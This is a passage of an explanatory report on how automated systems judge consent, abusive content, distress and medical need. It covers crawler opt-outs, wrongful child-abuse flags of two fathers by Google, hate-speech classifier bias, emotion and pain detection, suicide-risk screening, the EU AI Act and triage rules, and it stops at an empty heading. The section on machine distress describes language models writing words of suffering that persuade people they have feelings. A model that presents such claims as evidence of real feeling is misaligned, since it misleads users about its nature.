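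AI companies' demand for training data strained this convention. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in major training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A crawler that obeyed only robots.txt would therefore have treated about 40% of C4 as open even though the websites' terms restricted it.

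That difference matters in European law. Copyright owners can reserve their works from commercial data mining, but for works online the reservation has to be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer whose picture had appeared on a website with terms that prohibited automated use. Part of its reasoning was that the prohibition, written in ordinary language that any person could understand, was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place. Language models can now read such a sentence easily, so the argument should get weaker each year.

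By 2026 the signals had more support but were still fragmented. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting machine-readable reservations, and developers who signed the EU's code of practice have promised to follow robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, began work in 2025 on a vocabulary that would let website owners permit search but refuse AI training. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation, but it doesn't affect copies that already exist.

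### When a stored yes outlives the consent

When people change their minds about consent, the record usually stays the same. Suppose a company stores 1,000 permissions, all valid at the start. Each year, 10% of the people who still agree change their minds, and one in five of those tells the company, which deletes their record. After five years, 590 people still consent and 410 don't. The company has deleted 82 records, so 328 of the remaining 918, or 36%, are out of date.

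European law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and making it easy would increase the share of people who report a change of mind. An expiry date on consent would do more, because it doesn't depend on people remembering what they once clicked. But some people who still agree would ignore the request to renew and be recorded as refusing.

Neither measure retrieves data that has already left the company. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that removing images from a public training dataset doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded or models they have trained on it. Someone who withdraws permission for a photograph may get it taken off a website while an image model trained on it stays in use.

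The hardest case is a model adapted to generate intimate images of one person. Mai and colleagues point out that platforms have no equivalent of hash matching for such models. A platform could check a victim's complaint by running the model and comparing its pictures with a photograph of her, but this may create new intimate images of her after she has asked for them to stop. Researchers are trying to recognise the person from the model's internal numbers, without generating any images, but no method is reliable enough yet.

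## Sexual, abusive and hateful content: judging harm by surface features

Platforms write rules against exploitation, abuse and hatred, but enforce them with classifiers that look for surface features such as bare skin, a young face or a slur. A classifier can detect nudity in a photograph, for example, but cannot determine from the pixels whether the person shown consented.

### From a policy to a score

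A platform starts with a written policy, including its exceptions. Annotators label thousands of example posts according to the policy, and a model learns to predict their labels. The model then scores each new post, and the platform usually sets two thresholds. The platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

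Models can easily fail to learn the exceptions to a rule. If one in 200 training pictures of bare breasts comes from a health campaign, a model that never applies the health exception misclassifies only 0.5% of those pictures, so its developer may never notice.

In October 2020 a Brazilian woman posted about breast cancer on Instagram. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*, the post combined eight photographs of symptoms with written explanations, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Facebook, which owned Instagram, removed the post automatically, although its nudity policy had an exception for breast cancer awareness. The company restored the post after the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, selected the case, and the Board ruled against the removal in January 2021.

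The evidence for the exception was text within the picture, so the Oversight Board recommended better detection of text laid over images, along with human appeals in some cases. The Brazilian research centre InternetLab thought the policy itself was at fault. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, point out that the policy removes sexual imagery by default and that this wasn't an isolated incident. Such a default is a presumption rule that leaves the patient to show that an exception applies.

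The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) found a similar pattern in commercial image classifiers, which rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than photographs of men. According to Al Bawaba's *AI algorithms sexualize women's bodies*, Microsoft's tool classified a picture of a clinical breast examination as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity. Gianluca Mauro, one of the Guardian journalists, photographed himself without a shirt, and Microsoft's tool gave the photo a "racy" score of 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered more of him, the score rose to 97%.

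The journalists chose their own pictures, so the tests don't give an error rate. But that choice doesn't easily explain the bra result. The model had evidently learned to associate bras with pictures that annotators call racy. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suspects that most of those annotators were straight men.

### Two fathers and their doctors

In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem. When his wife arranged a video appointment, a nurse asked the parents to send photographs for the doctor to review beforehand. Mark's phone backed up his pictures to Google, which disabled his account two days later. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and more than a decade of photographs. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes his case and that of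 Cassio, a Houston father whose account Google closed a day later for the same reason.

Google's classifier for new abuse images had flagged both sets of pictures. A human moderator would then have checked them before Google reported the fathers to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Police in both cities investigated and cleared the men, but Google refused to restore the accounts, even after Mark sent it the police report.

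The reviewer didn't correct the classifier because both were judging the same pictures. Google's head of child safety operations told the newspaper that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. But redness is also only a proxy for a medical purpose, and a child with swelling may have no redness. The evidence of a medical purpose was in the messages to the doctor. Cassio showed his to a detective, who quickly cleared him.

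Google also found an older video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it was probably a family morning he had wanted to record. Again, Google could tell that the video showed nudity and a child, but not why someone had recorded it.

Locking the account also made the investigation harder, because the officer tried to reach Mark but his phone number and email address no longer worked. NCMEC's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021 included both toddlers.

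### Known images and new ones

Hash matching avoids most of this because somebody has already judged the original image and the software only has to recognise a copy. But it can't find abuse images that nobody has identified before. To find those, a platform needs a classifier like Google's, which can sometimes lead the police to a child who is still in danger.

The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) lists providers' error rates for the two methods. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 items that hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%. At Yubo, a social app that looks for new images and for grooming (adults approaching children for sexual purposes), moderators rejected 13% of flags, down from 20% the year before.

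Meta's figure of 0.12% isn't comparable, because Meta counts an error only when a user appeals and wins. Neither Google's method nor Meta's would have counted Mark's case as an error, since a reviewer had confirmed the flag and Google rejected his appeal.

The difference between matching and classifying grows with the size of the collection. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 (roughly three in a million) as abuse material. The table is for a hypothetical collection of that size with exactly 26,000 illegal items, all of which the tool finds.

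| False positive rate | Innocent items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | probably none | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 2.5 million | 3,840 | 87% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 0.3% |

According to the Commission, the rate in the top row is the lowest for any tool. A rate of one in a thousand would be very good for most image classifiers, but here it would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check. A provider that scans everything for new abuse images therefore has to set a very high threshold for flagging them, which means it will miss more abuse.

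A detection system can also correctly flag an abuse image but wrongly implicate the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended app developer Mark Russo's accounts after he uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. His report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months.

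### How many reports the police can use

Germany publishes some of the clearest figures. Its federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the federal police forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. Danish police received 10,918 reports that year and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five reports. Most EU countries don't tell the Commission how many reports they could act on.

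The other 48% in Germany are not necessarily false accusations, since some material breaks American law or a platform's rules without being a crime in Germany. Several reports can also concern one user, as Sweden told the Commission, which may explain part of the drop from 106,353 to 16,000. But the relevant reports aren't all proven crimes either. In September 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD, asked how many of them had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions, which are the numbers needed to judge the system.

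### When the child in the picture doesn't exist

NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Apparent age in a photograph is evidence of the person's date of birth, but a wholly generated figure has no date of birth against which to check an age estimate. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse already covers realistic images of children and people who appear to be children. For generated figures, apparent age is therefore the legal test itself and no longer a proxy.

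Many generated images do have a real victim, because the offender started from an ordinary photograph of a child. The software may make that child look older, so a classifier that relies on apparent age could pass the image. The Commission also warns that police who can't tell whether an image is real may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist, delaying help for real children.

### European law in December 2026

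EU privacy rules normally prevent providers from scanning private messages. A temporary exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. In July the EU adopted a new exemption, which runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

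The talks on a permanent law are largely about which kinds of detection to allow. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a leaked diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the Irish presidency made a late proposal to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would let providers scan messages on the phone before they are encrypted.

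Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December they still disagreed on the main points. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that delay puts children at risk. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

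Parliament's position would spare most people like Mark and Cassio, because new family photographs don't match a list of known images. But providers would also stop looking for children whose abuse isn't on any list. The governments' position would keep that search going but spare fewer people like Mark and Cassio. The error rates alone don't show which position is better.

### Slurs, dialect and quotation

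Text classifiers make similar mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. A classifier trained on one of them flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in a dialect associated with white Americans. The bias came at least partly from the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in.

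*HateCheck* (2021), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, used 3,728 short texts to test whether classifiers could tell hate speech from text that resembles it. Google's Perspective, a popular toxicity classifier, was right about only 28% of the texts in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves, and 16% of those that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. It wrongly flagged the rest as hateful.

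Annotators also disagree about what is hateful, and a single label hides this. Suppose 40% of possible annotators would call a post hateful and a company asks five of them at random. The majority will call it hateful 32% of the time, so the post's label depends on which five are chosen. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that the disagreements were systematic. Annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

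### Language models as moderators

A language model can read a platform's policy and apply it to a post. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that do this with any policy a developer supplies. A platform can then add an exception for breast cancer by writing one sentence, without labelling thousands of new pictures or posts. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that running such a model on all content is slow and expensive.

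Tests published in 2025 suggest that the old errors persisted. For *Lost in Moderation*, David Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services too often flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and too often missed hate speech that used coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. Some sentences put a slur into an otherwise neutral or friendly statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful almost regardless of context, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's meaning. People disagree about whether a friendly sentence containing a slur is acceptable, so neither approach is clearly mistaken.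 If a platform picks a model without settling this question itself, it leaves the decision to the model's developer.

Reclaimed slurs are harder because the right answer depends on who is speaking. For a 2024 study, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues wrote 109 templates of harmless uses of anti-LGBTQ slurs and had gender-queer annotators judge them. All five models in the study did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from the group the slur targets. Their F1 scores on those texts were at most 0.24 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged).

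The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at interpreting text than any of these, and they probably handle quotation well, since the evidence is in the text. But if a post is just a sentence with a slur in it and doesn't show who wrote it, a stronger model has no more evidence to use. Giving the model the author's profile would help, but then the platform would be inferring people's race or sexuality in order to moderate them.

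### What scale justifies

At five seconds per item, checking everything Microsoft scanned in 2024 by hand would take about 7,200 people working full time. Platforms argue that nobody could check this much material by hand, but a company of Microsoft's size could conceivably hire that many people. Strangers would then be looking at billions of private files, which seems a better argument for automated screening than the cost.

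Neither argument covers what happens after a flag. In 2024, Google received 216 appeals from people in the EU whose accounts it had suspended under the scanning rules, and it reinstated 19 accounts. At about four appeals a week, Google could have someone spend a day on each. Meta received about 76,900 appeals, which would occupy roughly ten full-time reviewers at 15 minutes each.

The scale of the screening does little to excuse a careless review of an appeal. An appeal reviewer who can ask for a doctor's message might catch what the first reviewer missed. EFF, a digital rights group, accepts that Google may decide which users it wants to host, but blames both Google's algorithm and its human review for what happened to Mark.

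Missing a case of abuse does much more harm than the loss of an email account. If a flag has even a modest chance of leading to a child who is being abused, a platform has good reason to pass it to trained investigators, although some innocent parents will then have to answer a detective's questions. But that doesn't justify cutting those parents off from their accounts. Google could have blocked the pictures, preserved the account for the police and let Mark keep his phone number, which the investigator was using to try to reach him.

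## Distress: reading faces, voices and messages

Distress is a state of mind, and a machine can detect only its signs. No message can therefore settle whether somebody is in distress, although a message to a doctor could explain why a father had photographed his son.

Suppose a patient with dementia grimaces in pain, and a nurse thinks the patient is angry. The pain is an inner state, the grimace is its expression, and the nurse's judgement is an interpretation. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse questions about the three. Photographs of people posing an emotion can show how observers interpret a face, but not whether they are right, because there is no inner emotion to check against. Yet two-thirds of psychology and neuroscience studies of face perception from 2000 to 2020 used just four sources of mostly posed pictures.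 A classifier could score 95% on such pictures even if none of its training pictures showed a person who was actually sad.

### How often the expected face appears

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines the common assumption that a scowl means anger and a frown means sadness. It reviews the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For each, it considers how often the expected face accompanies the emotion (reliability) and whether that face appears only with that emotion (specificity).

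The largest analysis they cite covers 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people showed the expected facial expression in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later version of the analysis, reports 13% for the complete expression and 23% when partial expressions are included.

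Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion. Without that rate, people building a detector can't tell how strongly a face indicates an emotion. If people frown in 22% of sad moments and 5% of other moments, a frown multiplies the odds of sadness by 4.4. If they frown in 20% of other moments, a frown multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

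Context also affects what people's faces show. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, the kind that wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly signals real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did.

Culture affects how people express emotions and how they interpret expressions. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Americans associate with fear as a threat. They found no study that measured spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, finds that spontaneous expressions in the better-studied countries are broadly similar but differ in intensity and frequency, with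 East Asian groups tending to show less. A detector with a threshold tuned on Americans would therefore probably miss more distress in Japan.

### The defence of facial expressions

Witkower, Rule and Tracy, who defend the link between basic emotions and facial expressions, interpret the same numbers differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), they point out that the association Durán and Fernández-Dols found is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also think it would have been larger if the analysis had not excluded some relevant studies, such as those of amusement.

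They are right that the association is real, but a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation (0.30²). It can therefore support a theory of emotion and still be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular employee is unhappy.

A second reply is that six emotions and six standard faces are too crude a test. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Passions*, argue that people express dozens of emotions with the face, body and voice, and that the failure of the six-emotion model doesn't show that faces are uninformative. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, followed up with 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos. Facial expressions averaged over many viewers were good predictors of the feelings reported for each video, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan,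 but predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate.

Participants were also told to use their faces expressively, so the results may overstate what faces reveal when people aren't trying to communicate. The averages are still impressive, and a film studio could use this method to tell whether a scene saddens audiences, though a school couldn't use it to identify a sad pupil in a class.

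### A pain score, step by step

Pain is a more promising target, because a small group of facial movements accompanies it fairly consistently. Researchers describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial expressions into numbered action units, each a visible muscle movement. A trained coder scores most units from 0 (absent) to 5 (as strong as possible). According to Prkachin and Hammal's *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (2021), learning the system takes about 100 hours and coding one minute of video takes about 100 minutes, so researchers want software to do the coding.

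The most widely used facial pain score is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI). As *Classification of elderly pain severity* describes, its inventors derived it from pictures of 129 people with shoulder pain. The formula is

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

AU4 stands for lowered brows, AU6 for raised cheeks, AU7 for tightened eyelids, AU9 for a wrinkled nose, AU10 for a raised upper lip and AU43 for closed eyes. Each "max" takes the higher score of two related movements, so the formula doesn't count nearly the same movement twice. Closed eyes add only one point, so the score runs from 0 to 16. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

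| | Patient in pain | Person smelling sour milk | Paralysed patient in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, brows lowered | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AU6, cheeks raised | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AU7, eyelids tightened | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| AU9, nose wrinkled | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AU10, upper lip raised | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AU43, eyes closed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PSPI | 3 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 1 |

The first two people get the same score, although only one is in pain. *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* cites researchers who advise against PSPI partly because it labels many disgusted or happy faces as painful. They also object that the score for a video frame can fall when the muscles relax, even if the pain continues.

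### Patients who can't say that they hurt

A facial score would be most useful for people who can't describe their pain. The evidence is fairly encouraging for people with dementia. Prkachin and Hammal cite a review of 37 studies in which the same facial movements distinguished pain from no pain whether or not people were cognitively impaired. PainChek, a smartphone tool that includes automated facial analysis, had good reliability and validity in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*. But when patients can't report their pain, researchers usually have to validate a tool against someone else's rating, which may miss the same pain the tool misses.

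Pain is harder to detect in intensive care. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, recorded 61 patients in Beijing after surgery. A standard machine-learning model that used the PSPI facial movements separated mild pain from no pain with 60% accuracy. Always answering "no pain" would have scored 57%, because 98 of the 173 recordings in that task showed no pain. The model separated severe pain from no pain with 77% accuracy. A model that used a different set of six movements and followed them over time reached 71% for mild pain and 85% for severe pain.

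Those figures may overstate how well the software performs. A nurse and a doctor produced the labels by rating each patient's facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and vocal sounds on a scale, so the labels depended partly on the face, which the software also used to predict them. All the patients could communicate pain in some way, so the researchers could also have tested the software against the patients' own reports.

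Cui and colleagues excluded patients who were deeply sedated, had taken muscle-blocking drugs, had dementia or couldn't report pain, so their results don't show how the software would perform for these patients. *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)*, a small trial that did include critically ill patients who couldn't communicate, reports that a facial device detected pain with nearly 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At those rates, the device would miss about one painful episode in five and raise a false alarm in about three of every ten painless ones.

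Sedation weakens facial movements without necessarily removing pain, and a drug that blocks the muscles stops those movements. The paralysed patient in the table scores 1 for closed eyes, the same as someone sleeping comfortably. A safe system would give no score in such cases, because a nurse who sees a low score may conclude that the patient needs no pain relief. Pulse and blood pressure can provide more evidence of pain, but they also respond to fear.

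Stoic patients are different because their facial muscles work. Prkachin and Hammal describe stoicism as a bias in how people report their pain, and suggest it may partly explain why men report less pain than women. A camera might detect a wince from pain that a patient does not mention. But patients can also keep their faces still on purpose, and then both their own pain report and the facial score will be too low.

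### Suicide risk in messages

Written messages can describe a feeling directly, so a language model doesn't have to infer it from muscle movements. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, because those models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

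The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is at least 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users cited in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

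These rates measure what the company's system detects in conversations, and the true share of people at risk may be much higher or lower. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. At a true rate of 0.15%, a detector that missed nobody and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other users would produce two false flags for every three correct ones. The company didn't publish its detector's precision or the share of real cases it finds.

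It did report that GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. An automated grader judged how well the model responded, and the figure does not measure how many people at risk it would detect. Clinicians who rated responses in related tests agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so experts often disagree about what a good response is.

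In the 2026 Nature Medicine paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues found a worrying failure of detection when they gave OpenAI's health service written cases, some of which involved suicidal thoughts. For one patient, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 attempts when the case described only his symptoms. It appeared in none of 16 when the case also included normal laboratory results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The banner also appeared more reliably when patients mentioned no specific method than when they named one, which is roughly the reverse of what a clinician would want.

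### People who deny it

Even software that read messages perfectly would miss distress that people don't express in them. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019), a meta-analysis by Catherine McHugh and colleagues, found that only about 41% of people who died by suicide had previously reported suicidal thoughts. In a 2003 study of patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving, Katie Busch, Jan Fawcett and Douglas Jacobs found that 78% had denied such thoughts in their last recorded conversation about them.

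Some of these denials may have been true at the time, since suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly. People may also tell a chatbot things they hide from a doctor who could admit them to hospital, so the share of silent cases could be lower online, but nobody can assume that it is. A system that finds no signs of risk should not tell a worried parent that their child is safe.

### Monitoring in schools

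Thousands of American schools use software that scans pupils' accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, has human reviewers check what its software flags before the company alerts a school. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) counts more than 8.7 million reviewed items in the 2024–25 school year and 482,203 incidents passed on to school districts, or about one for every 18 items reviewed.

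Many of those incidents may still be false alarms. An Associated Press analysis carried by MarketBeat covered more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts from ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. The analysis included every kind of alert, such as photographs wrongly flagged as nudity, so the share of false alarms among suicide alerts could be quite different.

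In Vancouver, Washington, school monitoring software flagged over 1,000 documents for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for violent threats. Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes false alarms there, including an essay about the importance of consent and a short story whose author had to go to the principal's office. A writer can create a despairing character without being in despair, so a detector has to distinguish a character's feelings from the writer's.

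Gaggle also says that it helped save 1,088 pupils' lives that year. According to Education Week (2021), an earlier count was based on reports from school districts or flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Such a plan requires an urgent response, but most people who consider suicide don't die by it, so counting every plan as a life saved exaggerates the benefit. An alert can still help a pupil who would have survived, because their unhappiness is reason enough for an adult to talk to them.

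The monitoring can also harm pupils who are in real distress. Reporters who investigated the software accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to Newsday. Pupils who learn that the school reads their private writing may stop writing about how they feel, which would leave the software with fewer signs of distress to detect.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ban covers placing such systems on the market and putting them into service, as well as using them. The Act's preamble criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also cites the imbalance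 of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils, which would remain a problem even if the technology became accurate.

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish an expression from the state behind it. For example, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, a system that detects a smile is doing emotion recognition only if it also infers that the person is happy. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that warns a drowsy lorry driver. The exceptions are narrow, and a company can't, for example, claim a medical reason for monitoring its staff for burnout.

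Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that many uses remain legal. A call centre may not analyse its workers' voices for anger, but the ban doesn't cover its customers' voices. The guidelines also limit the ban to biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns, and exclude the content of written text. The ban therefore stops a European school from using a webcam to infer that a pupil is sad, but not from scanning the pupil's essays for sadness, though data protection law may prevent that.

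That distinction makes some scientific sense, since a sentence about despair is usually better evidence of distress than a frown. It makes less sense as a way to protect privacy, because an essay can reveal far more about a pupil than a face does, and pupils are no more able to refuse a scan of their writing than a scan of their faces.

### Words of distress from a machine

When a person writes "I can't bear this", the words are evidence of distress because people seldom write them for no reason. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings, largely because of what it wrote in conversation. But such models learn from human text, which includes many descriptions of fear and pain.

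The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. In their essay, excerpted by YFile (2023), a system is gaming when it has no feelings but uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it does. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because a model trained to continue human writing will produce words of distress where a person would have written them.

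The problem can be stated as a ratio. Let *F* mean that a model feels distress and *W* that it writes "I am suffering". Reading the words multiplies the odds of *F* by

P(*W* | *F*) / P(*W* | not *F*).

If training makes the words equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and reading them should not change anyone's mind. The same applies to denials, because a developer can train a model to say it has no feelings whether or not that is true.

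Birch and others have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a model's statements about itself. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study inspired by experiments that tested how strong an electric shock had to be before hermit crabs abandoned their shells. In the study, language models played a game in which the highest-scoring choice came with a stated penalty of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. But human writing is full of people who give things up to avoid pain, so a model could have learned that pattern without feeling anything.

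Birch says there is no comprehensive test for sentience in AI, and Babic and Wilson argue that people are unlikely to establish in the foreseeable future whether systems like today's are conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing a system that has never had access to human discussions of consciousness, so that it couldn't just repeat them. For a language model, that would mean removing every passage about feelings from its training text, including the many that describe a feeling without naming it.

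## Medical need: triage rules and risk scores

Illness has many more measurable signs than distress does, from pulse to dozens of laboratory values. But "need" has at least three meanings in medicine: how ill a patient is, how quickly their prospects worsen, and how much treatment would help. Measurement can't settle which of these should decide who is treated first.

### Three meanings of need

Suppose an ambulance can take one of three casualties now and come back for another in an hour.

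| | Survival if left behind | Survival if taken now | Survival if taken in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Cara | 60% | 95% | 65% |

Ada is the most ill. Treatment would raise Ben's chance of survival the most, by 50 percentage points. Cara's case is the most urgent, because an hour's wait lowers her chance of survival by 30 points. Treating Cara and then Ben gives the highest expected number of survivors, 1.90. Treating Ada and then Ben gives only 1.60, but someone who gives priority to the worst off might accept that.

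Real systems differ in the same way. For years the American transplant network ranked most liver patients by their risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The lung score it adopted in 2005 also included expected survival after the transplant. Every survival figure in the table is a prediction, because instruments can measure only a patient's present state.

### START on three casualties

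A hospital and a fire department in California developed START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) in 1983 for accidents with more casualties than responders. It takes under a minute per person and needs no equipment.

1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe gets a red tag (immediate), and someone who doesn't gets a black one (dead or beyond help).
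3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. So does one with no pulse at the wrist.
5. So does one who can't follow a simple command. Everyone else gets a yellow tag (delayed).

Here is the rule applied to three invented casualties.

| | Woman with a torn spleen | Deaf man with a broken leg | Man with an unsurvivable head wound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can walk | Yes | No | No |
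| Breaths per minute | 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Pulse at the wrist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows a spoken command | Yes | No | No |
| Tag | Green | Red | Red |

The woman can walk, so nobody counts her breaths and she is treated last, although she is bleeding internally and could die within hours. The deaf man gets a red tag because he didn't hear the command. The man with the head wound may have no chance of surviving and still occupy the only surgeon.

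START's checks mostly measure urgency, since failing breathing, circulation or consciousness can kill within minutes. Whether treatment would help matters only for the black tag. Under SALT, a newer American rule, responders also judge whether a casualty is likely to survive with the resources available. That would free the surgeon, but the responder has only seconds to make the prognosis.

In *Does START Triage Work?* (2009), Christopher Kahn and colleagues checked START against hospital outcomes for 148 people hurt in a 2002 train crash. Responders had given red tags to 22 people, but only two of them needed one. The tags were too urgent for 79 people and not urgent enough for three. That bias is sensible when there are plenty of ambulances, but if there are only two, the 20 people who could have waited compete for them with the two who couldn't.

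### Triage by drone and robot

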